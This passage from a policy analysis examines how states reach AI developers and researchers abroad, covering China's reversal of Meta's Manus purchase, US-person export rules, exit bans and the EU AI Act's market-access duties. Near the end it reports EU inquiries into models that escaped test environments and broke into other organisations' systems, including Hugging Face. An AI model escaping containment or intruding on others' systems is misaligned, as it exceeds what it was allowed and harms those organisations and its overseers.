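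But the word "project" may mean less than the lawyers think. *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), the English version from the state news agency Xinhua, describes the prohibition as covering "the Manus acquisition project", which could simply mean the deal. The Chinese sentence allows both readings. Either way, Beijing left open which companies, technology, data and staff the order covered, so regulators could decide later what counted as undoing the purchase.

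### Why other laws suited Beijing less well

Many lawyers and policy analysts had expected China to use export controls, according to Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS*. But China's catalogue of restricted technologies has no specific entry for AI agents or large language models. The closest entry covers recommendation algorithms, along with some speech and interface technology designed for Chinese and minority languages. To use export controls, regulators would have had to show that Manus's technology fitted an entry written for other technologies.

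China had successfully used data law against the ride-hailing company Didi, which it investigated in 2021 after Didi listed its shares in New York. Data law fitted Manus poorly because Manus stored its data abroad. O'Melveny adds that regulators could not have used data rules or export controls to reverse a change of ownership, only to penalise the transfer of particular files or technology.

The competition authority can review mergers that companies didn't have to report, but it would have needed evidence that the deal harmed competition and would have had to publish a decision explaining its reasons. Under the 2021 measures, regulators needed only a finding about national security, which they didn't have to publish, and the procedure takes at most about 150 working days.

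### What gave the order force

Chinese authorities stopped Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, from leaving the country. Officials couldn't seize shares in Singapore or send inspectors to Meta's offices in California, but both men were in China. The buyer of a start-up with 105 employees pays largely for the people who run it, so the exit bans reduced the value of what Meta had bought even before the NDRC ruled. They also gave the two men a strong personal reason to help reverse the sale.

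China also had leverage over Meta. Meta's social networks are blocked in China, but Chinese companies advertise heavily on them to reach customers abroad. Meta's accounts show about US$18 billion in revenue from China in 2024, roughly nine times what it reportedly paid for Manus. The Asia Pacific Foundation thinks this revenue likely explains why Meta complied without a challenge.

No other government obstructed China's order. It came less than three weeks before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, and the Asia Pacific Foundation found no meaningful American resistance to it. Singapore said that the affair had broken no local law and that it respected other countries' security concerns, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026).

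Morgan Lewis concludes that such an order is easier to enforce the more ties the parties still have with China. If Xiao and Ji had stayed in Singapore, had no close family in China, and had sold Manus to a company without Chinese customers or suppliers, the NDRC could have issued the same order but would have had little to threaten them or the buyer with.

### Undoing the deal

The separation took about four months. In June, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported that Meta had put up a data barrier between the two companies and told its staff to stop using Manus. The founders were then trying to raise US$1 billion to buy Manus back.

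They bought it back with Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG (formerly Sequoia China), all earlier investors, at a valuation of US$2 billion. IThome's *Manus 母公司蝴蝶效应宣布完成超 5 亿美元新一轮融资，腾讯、红杉中国等继续加持*, which cites Bloomberg, says that regulators refused to let new investors join the buyback because they wanted to restore the previous ownership exactly. But Tencent took over Benchmark's stake and became the largest outside shareholder, which left the company with more Chinese ownership than before. Benchmark kept a profit of several times its investment.

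Manus resumed independent operation on 1 September. On 8 October it announced that it had raised more than US$500 million at a valuation of US$4 billion. This made the reversal fairly painless, because Meta recovered its money and the Chinese investors had a stake in a company now worth twice as much. If AI valuations had collapsed in the meantime, the founders might have been unable to raise US$2 billion, and Beijing would have had to choose between leaving Manus with Meta and destroying it.

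The technology was harder to separate than the shares. By the time of the June report, Meta had owned Manus for more than five months and had moved quickly to integrate its product and staff. In August, Manus deleted some users' data from the period under Meta, after giving them a chance to back it up, but what Meta's engineers had learned could not be deleted. UDN's *拓陸市場？Manus創始人肖弘在北京成立新公司 全資持股主營AI軟體* notes that Manus has not announced how the two companies divided the intellectual property.

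### Where the research is now

Manus has not moved back to China. In early December 2026 it still had its overseas headquarters in Singapore, with just over a hundred staff, and a presence in Japan and San Francisco, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *财经人语：卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳*. The authorities have lifted the exit bans, and Xiao has been travelling between China and Singapore.

Manus is, however, building a team in China to develop products for the Chinese market. Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound* lists engineers for AI agents and language-model algorithms among the people Manus wanted to hire in September. All 17 jobs it advertised in October were in Beijing. Eastmoney's *Manus创始人在北京成立蝴蝶新生科技公司* (2026) reports that Xiao set up a software company there on 30 November and owns all of it. The company's registered capital is only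 1,000 yuan, so it may be little more than a legal shell for now.

Stefanie Kam of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore told Lianhe Zaobao that Manus had undergone a restructuring that tied it more closely to Beijing, rather than a rebirth. That seems true of its owners and plans. But there is no public evidence that the researchers who left in 2025 have returned, and the published order did not require them to. Manus could equally be hiring in Beijing just to sell to the large Chinese market, which it had given up to please American investors.

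### Decree No. 837

Beijing intervened only when Meta bought Manus, several months after the company had left China. The State Council, China's cabinet, has since given officials a way to intervene earlier through the Regulations on Outward Investment (Decree No. 837). It adopted the regulations ten days before the Manus order and published them on 1 June 2026, and they took effect on 1 July.

The Asia Pacific Foundation reads the regulations very broadly, as requiring government approval for outbound investment that involves Chinese-linked assets, goods, technology, personnel or training. On that reading, a start-up would need permission before transferring its code and engineers to a new company in Singapore. A company that defies an order risks a fine of up to 10 percent of the deal's value, and the employees responsible face personal fines and possibly criminal charges. The foundation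 also warns that officials could apply the regulations to earlier deals, although the Manus order didn't mention the regulations.

The maximum fine for a US$2.5 billion purchase would be US$250 million, which is small next to Meta's Chinese advertising revenue. The maximum is lower for smaller deals, so a start-up that moved abroad as part of a US$75 million funding round would risk US$7.5 million, which investors might well accept as a cost of leaving. The threat to individuals is probably the stronger deterrent, at least for people who intend to visit China again.

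Most of the effect may never show up in a published case. Geopolitechs explains that companies often ask Chinese regulators about a deal while still designing it, and drop it if the answer is discouraging. Vaguer rules will lead more companies to ask first.

### How much the case proves

China showed that it could follow a company across a border and reverse a sale between two foreign firms. But it was trying to keep technology and talent out of American hands, which is much easier to check than compliance with a safety rule. A sale happens once, usually in public, and regulators can see from the share register whether it has been reversed. If Beijing had wanted Manus to stop a dangerous line of research, replacing Meta with Tencent as its main backer would not have been enough. Officials would have had to keep monitoring the engineers' work in Singapore, where the NDRC cannot inspect an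 office without Singapore's consent.

The same pressure could still support a safety rule in some cases. A government that held a company's founders, or could cut off a tenth of its owner's revenue, could demand that the company end a training run as easily as it could demand an end to a merger. But it would have trouble confirming that the company had obeyed. The company could also keep a copy of a model's weights after handing them back, which it could not do with shares.

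Brian Wong, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, calls Manus an outlier. It was an unusually inviting target, because Chinese state media had celebrated it as the next DeepSeek, it sold itself to Meta within months of leaving China, and its founders came within reach of the Chinese authorities. China has since blocked another deal between foreign companies, the Japanese group SoftBank's US$5.4 billion purchase of a robotics business from the Swiss company ABB. That business, however, has operations in China, and SoftBank and ABB are considering a sale that excludes them. Meta could not have saved its purchase that way, because Beijing objected to the transfer of Manus itself.

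Companies already established in China now have less to gain from moving to Singapore. Beijing may still treat them as Chinese, and Morgan Lewis points out that American regulators could cite Beijing's claim as proof that the companies never really left. Founders who have not yet built anything can leave earlier or start abroad, so that no Chinese company ever owns the code and no team moves out of Beijing. Chinese regulators would then have much less basis for acting under the 2021 measures, and any hold China kept would be over the founders themselves.

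## Laws that bind citizens and researchers abroad

Chinese officials could pressure Manus's founders because both men were in China. A state has less power over researchers who have left, but nationality jurisdiction lets it criminalize its citizens' work abroad and prosecute them if they return. The United States has such a law for some kinds of technical work, though not for AI training in general.

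### The US-person rule

Most US export controls apply to goods, software or technology, but Section 744.6 of the Export Administration Regulations restricts people's activities and can apply even when no American product is involved. An American engineer who repairs a Japanese machine in a Shanghai chip factory may be violating it.

The term "US person" covers citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *US Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* explains. It also covers companies incorporated in the United States and their foreign branches, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Update on Restrictions on U.S. Persons Activities Under the Biden Administration*. Anyone physically in the country counts too, so an Indian researcher on a work visa in San Francisco is a US person until she leaves.

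Without a licence, a US person may not "support" chemical or biological weapons anywhere, nuclear explosives or missiles in certain countries, or military intelligence in several countries, including China and Russia. eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, which reproduces the text in force in August 2026, defines support to include moving foreign goods from one country to another. Support also includes "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may help one of these activities, so the rule can apply to financiers and negotiators as well as engineers.

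In October 2022 BIS applied this weapons rule to China's chip industry. Section 744.6 lets the agency notify US persons that an activity could amount to support for weapons, and they then need a licence for it. BIS gave such notice for advanced chips, arguing that they help China develop weapons of mass destruction. US persons then needed a licence to deliver even wholly foreign items to Chinese plants that made advanced chips, to authorise such deliveries, or to service equipment there.

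The rule is narrower than the ban on Americans working in Chinese chipmaking that the press often described. It covers deliveries, servicing and the decisions behind them, and it now expressly excludes clerical work, published information and fundamental research. An American who only designed circuits for a Chinese company might not need a licence. Lawyers were still cautious, and the firm ArentFox Schiff thought the rule would make it very difficult, if not impossible, for US persons to do engineering research for Chinese chip companies.

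#### The exemption for allied companies

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised the rule. It extended the chip provisions to the other arms-embargoed countries in Group D:5, but exempted individuals who work for companies headquartered in the United States or in certain friendly countries, unless a company from Macau or a D:5 country holds a majority stake in the employer. The rule no longer stopped an American at ASML in the Netherlands from serving Chinese customers. A freelancer with one Dutch and one Chinese client would need a licence only for covered work for the Chinese client.

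BIS said it wanted to avoid unduly restricting Americans' ability to work for such companies. One commenter had pointed out that no ally had placed similar limits on its own nationals, so a Dutch engineer could legally do work that an American colleague could not.

If Congress or BIS copied this exemption into a frontier AI rule, the rule would have a large gap. The friendly countries include Britain, Japan and Singapore, where a departing developer might well want to go. An American could then help train a prohibited model in London if the company had its headquarters there.

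#### Whether the rule covers AI training

The rule covers AI training only in special cases. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) warns US persons that they may need a licence to help train a model for a company headquartered in China or another D:5 country if they know the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning does not apply to an American who improves a shopping assistant for Alibaba, but if she learns that a military intelligence agency will use the model, she needs a licence to continue.

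The statement makes it harder to claim ignorance, even though it isn't a regulation. Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* describes such guidance as giving exporters "knowledge" that can trigger a licence requirement. Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes in the November 2026 chip rule includes none to section 744.6.

BIS might be able to go further without Congress. The ban on supporting chemical and biological weapons applies worldwide, so the agency could give notice that training certain models could support such weapons, much as it did for chips. Such a notice would be easiest to defend for a model trained on dangerous biological data. A general limit on the size of training runs would be hard to defend, because the Export Control Reform Act directs the president to control US persons' activities for a list of purposes that mostly concern weapons and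 foreign military or intelligence services.

### What Americans in Chinese chipmaking did

BIS announced the original rule on 7 October 2022, and companies reacted within a week. Naura, a Beijing chip equipment maker, told its American employees to stop work on research projects immediately, and ASML told its US-based staff to stop all contact with Chinese customers. Gordon (2022), in *Biden's chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China's semiconductor firms*, collected these reports and cited Nikkei Asia's estimate that the rule could affect hundreds of executives and professionals.

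Later that month the memory maker YMTC reportedly asked Americans in core technical posts to leave. The Fox Business headline *Chinese chip maker fires all American workers* is misleading, since the request went only to people in those posts. A commentary carried by WITA, a Washington trade association, describes panic on social media among engineers on both sides of the Pacific, who had not been given a chance to comment on the rule.

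All this happened before BIS had penalised anyone under the new provisions, so the threat was enough. But the employers also had reason to obey, because Naura and YMTC wanted to keep buying whatever American parts and machines they still could. BIS later warned that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List if they directed Americans to do such work. A foreign AI laboratory that already had no access to American technology would have much less reason to send its American staff home.

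Some Americans stayed but changed roles. Two naturalised US citizens, Du Zhiyou and Huang Qing, left the board of AMEC, a Shanghai company that makes etching machines. Both cited personal reasons, and Du stayed on as deputy general manager and a core technical employee, the South China Morning Post reported. Shen reports in *China's top chip equipment maker sees two US executives step aside* that two more Americans at AMEC, Ni Tuqiang and Yang Wei, gave up their status as "core technical personnel" but remained employees. It is hard to tell from these changes of title whether the men's daily work changed.

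#### Giving up US citizenship

Gerald Yin, AMEC's founder and chairman, gave up his US citizenship. The company's annual report for 2022 listed him as American, and its report for 2024 listed him as a Chinese national, according to Yicai Global's *Yin Zhiyao, the founder of China Micro Semiconductor, renounced his American citizenship* (2025). In January 2026 he was planning to sell some of his AMEC shares to pay tax arising from the change, according to GMT Eight's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026).

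The timing suggests that the US-person rule played a part in Yin's decision. But some eminent Chinese-born scientists had renounced US citizenship before the rule existed, including the physicist Yang Chen-ning and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, whose decisions became public in 2017 (South China Morning Post, *Award-winning scientists give up US nationality to become Chinese citizens*). Yin's is the best-documented case from the chip industry, but one case can't show how many people would do the same.

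Renouncing US citizenship is slow and can be expensive. An American normally has to appear in person before a US consular officer abroad, and needs a second nationality to avoid becoming stateless. Anyone with a net worth of $2 million or more generally owes tax as if they had sold their assets the day before renouncing. An AI researcher with shares in a frontier developer could owe a lot, although a foreign employer keen to hire her could pay the tax. Renouncing doesn't cancel liability for earlier offences, but it frees her from later duties based on citizenship alone.

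### Germany's stem cell law

Germany's Stem Cell Act of 2002 shows how such a law can affect scientists who work across borders. It prohibited researchers from importing or using human embryonic stem cells without a licence, and allowed licences only for cells derived abroad before 1 January 2002. The maximum penalty was three years in prison.

The act itself didn't regulate what Germans did in other countries, but they could still be prosecuted under general criminal law. Under the German Criminal Code, someone in Germany who assists with conduct abroad can be guilty even if that conduct is legal there. The code also covers offences that German public officials commit abroad in connection with their duties, and many German professors are civil servants. A professor from Bonn who used newer cells on a research visit to Stockholm, or emailed advice to the Swedish team, therefore risked prosecution.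 A German who had simply moved to a Californian laboratory was much safer, because for ordinary citizens the code generally requires the conduct to be a crime in the other country too.

Germany's main research funder, the DFG, complained that this uncertainty kept German scientists out of international projects. In 2008 parliament limited the offence to cells in Germany and moved the cut-off date to 1 May 2007. Germany seems not to have prosecuted any scientist for work abroad in the six years before that change.

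The law, then, had an effect without any trials. It worried scientists who kept a post in Germany and collaborated abroad, but those who emigrated had little to fear, so it affected the wrong people if the aim was to stop research from moving away. A similar AI law would most affect people like a professor in Boston who advises a laboratory in Toronto, unless it also covered emigrants.

### Prosecuting Americans for conduct abroad

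The US PROTECT Act of 2003 made it a federal crime for a citizen or permanent resident to travel abroad and sexually abuse a child there, with a maximum sentence of 30 years. In 2013 Congress extended the law to Americans who live abroad. Prosecutors have won dozens of convictions under it.

In one of the first cases, the United States relied on help from a children's charity and the Cambodian government. The charity became suspicious of Michael Clark, an American who spent most of his time in Cambodia, and Cambodian police arrested him in 2003. The Cambodian government let the United States take over the case. Clark pleaded guilty but challenged Congress's power to pass the law, and a federal appeals court ruled against him in 2006.

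The United States depended on Cambodia for the arrest, the witnesses and custody of the defendant. Cambodia helped because child abuse is also a crime there, whereas unapproved AI training probably would not be a crime in a host country.

Bribery is a closer comparison in some ways, because the offence takes place inside companies and the evidence is mostly documents. Since 1998 the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act has covered bribes that US citizens and companies pay entirely outside the country. Prosecutors rely heavily on companies that report their own misconduct and on foreign authorities that investigate the same bribes.

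American prosecutors have had trouble applying the bribery statute to foreign participants. Lawrence Hoskins, a British executive at a subsidiary of the French engineering group Alstom, allegedly helped arrange bribes in Indonesia for the benefit of an American sister company. An appeals court ruled in 2018 that prosecutors couldn't use conspiracy law to reach a foreigner whom the statute didn't cover. A jury later convicted him as an agent of the American company, but the trial judge overturned those bribery convictions, and the appeals court upheld that decision in 2022.

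Enforcement also depends on who is president. In February 2025 Donald Trump paused new investigations under the bribery law, arguing that it disadvantaged American companies against foreign rivals. The Justice Department resumed investigations in June with narrower priorities. AI companies could make the same complaint about a law that barred Americans from work that foreigners could still do.

### A ban on helping to train a prohibited model

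Suppose Congress bars US citizens and permanent residents from knowingly helping anyone, anywhere, train a model with more than 10^26 operations unless the US government has approved the run. An American engineer then leaves San Francisco for a laboratory in Abu Dhabi that is planning such a run.

**Detection.** The US government could probably find out where an American researcher abroad works. The United States taxes its citizens on worldwide income, so she has to declare her salary, and foreign banks report accounts held by Americans to the US tax authorities. Prosecutors normally need a court order to use tax returns in a case that isn't about tax, but they could often get the same information from former colleagues or professional networking sites. Learning what she does at work is much harder. The government would probably need an informant, and could offer rewards to get one.

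Prosecutors would have to show that the training run exceeded the limit, that the engineer helped with it, and that she knew it exceeded the limit. The training logs are on servers in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirati government could refuse to hand them over. Prosecutors might instead rely on emails held by American companies, a technical report that the laboratory published, or testimony from an American colleague who had come home and wanted a lighter sentence. The engineer could reply that she only wrote data-cleaning software, or that her manager had told her the run would stay below the limit.

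Congress could make the case much easier to prove by publishing a list of developers that train prohibited models and banning all employment with them. Prosecutors would then need little more than a contract and some payslips. Section 744.6 already takes a similar approach to weapons, since it covers any employment that the person knows may help. But such a ban would also cover the laboratory's accountants and recruiters, and perhaps researchers who had joined to make its models safer.

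If Congress borrowed the penalties for export offences, a researcher who broke the law abroad could face up to 20 years in prison. US courts can't begin a criminal trial without the defendant, however, so prosecutors would have to wait until she came home or visited a country willing to extradite her. A grand jury could indict her in the meantime, and if it did so within the usual five-year limit, she couldn't escape the charge by staying away longer. The government could also try to cancel her passport. The Supreme Court allowed this in 1981 for Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing American agents abroad. A civil fine wouldn't require a criminal trial, and the government could collect it from any savings she had left in the United States.

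A law that binds only citizens abroad would miss foreign researchers, who could leave the country and continue their work. No public count shows how many frontier researchers are citizens of the country where they work. The closest figure comes from the think tank MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker, which traced the careers of people who had papers accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among those at American institutions, 37 percent had earned their first degree in the United States and 38 percent in China.

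About 63 percent had therefore studied somewhere else first. This measures education, not citizenship, and it includes academics who don't work on frontier models. Many of these people have also become citizens or permanent residents since. If half of them have, and everyone with an American first degree is a US citizen, the law would fail to bind

0.63 × 0.5 ≈ 0.32

or about a third of the researchers once they had left the country. Permanent residents could add to that share by giving up their green cards, which is simpler than renouncing citizenship.

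A developer planning to move could send its foreign researchers to Abu Dhabi and keep the Americans in San Francisco on work that remained legal. The law would still make such a move harder, because few companies could easily do without most of their team, but the training run might go ahead.

### Controls on what researchers know

US law can also restrict what foreign researchers learn. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in its office, the regulations treat this as an export to her country (a "deemed export"), and the company may need a licence first. Permanent residents are exempt.

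A related US rule covers some foreigners whom laws based on nationality do not. BIS cautioned in 2023 that anyone, American or foreign, who acquires controlled technology or source code in the United States may need a licence to release it later to Chinese nationals. An Indian engineer who took controlled chip designs from California to Singapore would still be bound by US law when she showed them to a Chinese colleague.

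Both rules apply only to controlled technology, and much of what an AI researcher knows is not controlled. Model weights no longer have their own export classification, and no category covers general knowledge of how to train a large model.

The regulations don't cover published information or the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. A researcher who couldn't legally give a method to a foreign laboratory could often make it available to that laboratory by publishing it.

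The First Amendment would make it hard for Congress to close this route. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which concerned export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech. The government can still restrict protected speech, but it needs a strong justification.

A ban on working with a foreign developer would be easier to defend. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups training and expert advice, even for peaceful purposes. The Court stressed that the law covered only work done in coordination with such groups or under their direction, and left people free to speak and write independently. An American engineer who advised the Abu Dhabi laboratory under contract would have a weaker case than one who published the same advice. But the Court also deferred heavily to the government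 on terrorism, and it might defer less in a case about a commercial AI company.

### Stopping researchers from leaving

A state that doubts it can punish its researchers abroad may try to keep them at home. Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. Governments may limit this right by law where necessary for purposes such as national security. The committee that monitors the treaty has said that knowing state secrets isn't enough by itself to justify keeping someone in the country. A blanket travel ban on everyone who knows how to train a frontier model would therefore be difficult to defend.

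The United States has been a party since 1992 to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the freedom to leave any country. The Supreme Court had already recognised in *Kent v. Dulles* (1958) that travel abroad is part of the liberty protected by the Constitution. A ban on training AI models abroad would raise fewer problems here than a ban on travel, since an engineer could still go to Abu Dhabi and do other work.

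China, which signed the treaty in 1998 but has never ratified it, has gone much further. In 2025 officials reportedly advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States. By May 2026 some AI professionals at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed approval before any trip abroad. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, says officials chose people for their importance to the country as well as their seniority. China had long imposed such limits on nuclear scientists and executives of state firms, but rarely on employees of private firms.

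In September China extended the limits to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, requiring approval even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources, who didn't know how many people the limits covered.

*Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) reports that a separate public rule took effect on 15 September, allowing exit bans on people suspected of breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that may threaten industrial or technological security. Because the rule requires only suspicion, officials can keep a researcher in China before any court has found that she did something wrong.

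These exit controls are more reliable than the threat of prosecution, because a border guard can stop a researcher without proving what she would have done abroad. They also give ambitious engineers a reason to leave before they are important enough to be listed. Bloomberg's reports mention this risk. It would be greatest for students and junior staff, whose departure a government is least likely to notice.

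### How much such laws would deter

Laws that bind citizens abroad work best against people who expect to come home. An engineer with children at an American school, ageing parents in Ohio and shares in her old company would have a great deal to lose by spending two years on an illegal training run. She would remain at risk for as long as the charge stood. Such a law could also help an employee whose company wanted to move her abroad, since she could refuse on the grounds that the work would be a crime.

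A government wouldn't have to deter everyone, because training a frontier model takes a large team that includes some people whose experience is rare. If a third of a company's most experienced people refused to leave, the others might need months to replace them. The rapid response in October 2022 makes it plausible that many would refuse, although most of the people who responded then could keep their careers by changing employer or duties.

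The law would have the least influence over a researcher who had already settled abroad, sold her house and taken another nationality. Yin's renunciation shows that a senior figure will sometimes give up citizenship. A well-funded foreign government could also offer citizenship and money to the few people it needed most.

Foreign researchers might also avoid the United States altogether. Gordon reports that more than 1,400 Chinese academics gave up US affiliations in 2021, 22 percent more than the year before. The Justice Department was then running the China Initiative, a campaign against technology theft. The government ended it in 2022, acknowledging a perception that it unfairly targeted people of Chinese origin. The pandemic and better jobs in China may account for some of the departures. But if foreigners came to believe that a few years in an American laboratory would expose them to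 prosecution later, some would start their careers elsewhere, and the United States would have neither their work nor any legal hold over them.

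## Market access: how the EU binds developers based elsewhere

An engineer who settles in Abu Dhabi and gives up her US citizenship is largely beyond the reach of American law, but her new employer still needs customers. The European Union has about 450 million people and many businesses willing to pay for AI, so it can set terms even for a developer with no office, staff or chips in Europe. It does this through market-access conditions, which are requirements a seller must meet to offer a product in a territory, wherever the seller is based. The EU's AI rules depend on these conditions more than American rules do because the EU has few frontier developers of its own.

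### What triggers the AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Article 2). A company does this when it first supplies the model there as part of its commercial activity, even if the model is free.

If a developer trains a model in Abu Dhabi and sells subscriptions in Germany, the EU has territorial jurisdiction because the sale takes place on its territory. Other states accept this basis for jurisdiction most easily, and the EU doesn't need to claim power over Emirati companies or over the distant effects of a training run. The Act's duties for model providers don't apply if the developer never offers the model to Europeans.

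Before the developer starts selling, it must appoint a representative established in the EU (Article 54). The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises model providers, can then send its questions to the representative instead of to the developer in Abu Dhabi. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Providers of open-source models don't need a representative unless their models pose systemic risks.

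The representative gives the EU a local contact but little to seize, because the Act's fines for model providers fall on the developer. No one else in the supply chain shares the developer's responsibility either. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Act's duties for importers and distributors apply only to finished AI systems, not to general-purpose models.

All model providers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Open-source providers are exempt from some of the documentation duties. Under one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, a provider should meet the copyright duty wherever the training took place.

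This recital addresses the copyright gap that Lancieri and colleagues illustrated with Google Books, but may not close it completely. Recitals guide courts but don't create duties of their own, and the article itself requires only a policy for complying with EU copyright law. If the courts decide that EU copyright law doesn't cover copying in Ohio, the policy might need to include little about training there.

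#### Models with systemic risk

Developers of the most capable models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations (Article 51). That is about half of what outsiders estimate GPT-4's training took, and a tenth of the threshold in the proposed FRONTIER Act. The Commission can change the threshold, and a developer whose model exceeds it can argue that the model doesn't pose such a risk.

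Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would, and to assess and reduce its systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the computers that hold it.

### How a condition on sale reaches into training

Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use, so a developer's duties can begin before release. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts submitted to the Commission in July 2025, sets out what this means in practice. The code is voluntary, but according to Mondaq, the Commission accepts it as an adequate way to show compliance. A developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets the same legal duties.

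Suppose the developer in Abu Dhabi signs the code and plans a 90-day training run of 10^26 operations for a model it will sell in Europe.

1. It estimates the total computation in advance. At a steady pace the run will pass 10^25 operations after nine days. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will, so the deadline may fall before training has even begun.
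2. During training it runs lighter tests at points it has chosen beforehand, for example whenever the computation reaches a certain amount.
3. It protects the weights against theft, starting well before the model is on sale.
4. Before release it carries out a full risk assessment, normally with help from independent evaluators. The assessment must cover chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation of people.
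5. It decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and reports its reasoning to the AI Office. If the risk isn't acceptable, it has to reduce the risk before going ahead.

Much of this happens in a data centre that EU officials can't enter without Emirati consent. They can still put pressure on the developer, because it has to produce the evidence if it wants to keep selling in the EU.

What the developer hands over is difficult to check. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which several research and advocacy groups complain to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The code also lets developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies with equally dangerous models could reach different decisions and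 both comply.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn from the market. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer can be fined just for refusing a request for information, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

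Because the maximum fine depends on worldwide turnover, a developer can't lower it by moving its headquarters or booking its European sales elsewhere. But courts rarely enforce a foreign government's fines, so a developer with no assets in Europe would pay mainly to keep selling there.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026), while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In some, the Office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

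In November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's models, for example, had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

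Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The report relies on unnamed sources, and a spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The sources said that the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, although the Act exempts some research. If the Commission establishes that they do, a company that sells chatbots in the EU will be accountable to the Commission for how it runs experiments in California.

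### Bradford's five conditions

A developer that obeys EU rules in Europe could still ignore them elsewhere. *The Brussels Effect* (2012), by Columbia University law professor Anu Bradford, named and described the opposite outcome, in which EU rules become global without treaties or threats. Her *Exporting Standards* (2014) gives five conditions for this: a large market, the capacity to regulate, a preference for strict rules, a regulated target that can't easily move away, and products that are expensive to split by region. Frontier AI meets some of these conditions much better than others.

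The EU's influence over a company depends on how much the company sells there relative to elsewhere. American carmakers sold virtually no cars in the EU, so its rules on recyclable parts and toxic metals had little effect on them, while Japanese and Korean carmakers with large European sales adapted. Frontier developers with many European subscribers are more like the Japanese and Korean firms. But Bradford adds that a seller depends less on a market if it can divert its goods to another one. A developer that is short of chips can do this easily by using the chips that served Europeans to serve customers in India.

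Regulatory capacity is the expertise to write and apply rules and the power to shut out companies that break them. The EU formally has that power. Its expertise is growing, with a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser from Oxford, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. But Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office probably does need more people, since it learns of incidents from newspapers.

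Only a strict rule can spread in this way, because a company that meets the strictest standard usually meets the laxer ones too. The EU's duties for frontier models are stricter than anything in US federal law, but fairly mild compared with a limit on training, since a developer that tests and documents its model properly can generally keep making it more powerful.

The AI Act fits Bradford's theory most closely in its choice of target. Bradford contrasts consumers, who stay where they are, with capital, which can leave. The EU attached its rules to sales, so a developer that moves from San Francisco to Singapore has the same duties in Europe as before. If the EU had instead limited training runs on European soil, developers could have trained in Ohio and lost very little. A market-access condition avoids much of the offshoring problem, as long as the developer wants European customers.

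The last condition, that products are expensive to vary by region, determines whether a company that complies in Europe will follow the same rules everywhere. A company can easily sell a different phone charger in each country, but a frontier developer trains one very expensive model and serves it to the whole world. Whether it can comply with an EU duty only in Europe depends on whether the duty applies to the model or to the service built around it.

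| Duty or restriction | Can the developer confine it to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Testing the model for dangerous abilities | Hardly, because the same weights serve every region |
| Protecting the weights from theft | No, because a thief can take any copy |
| Leaving certain works out of the training data | Only by training a second model |
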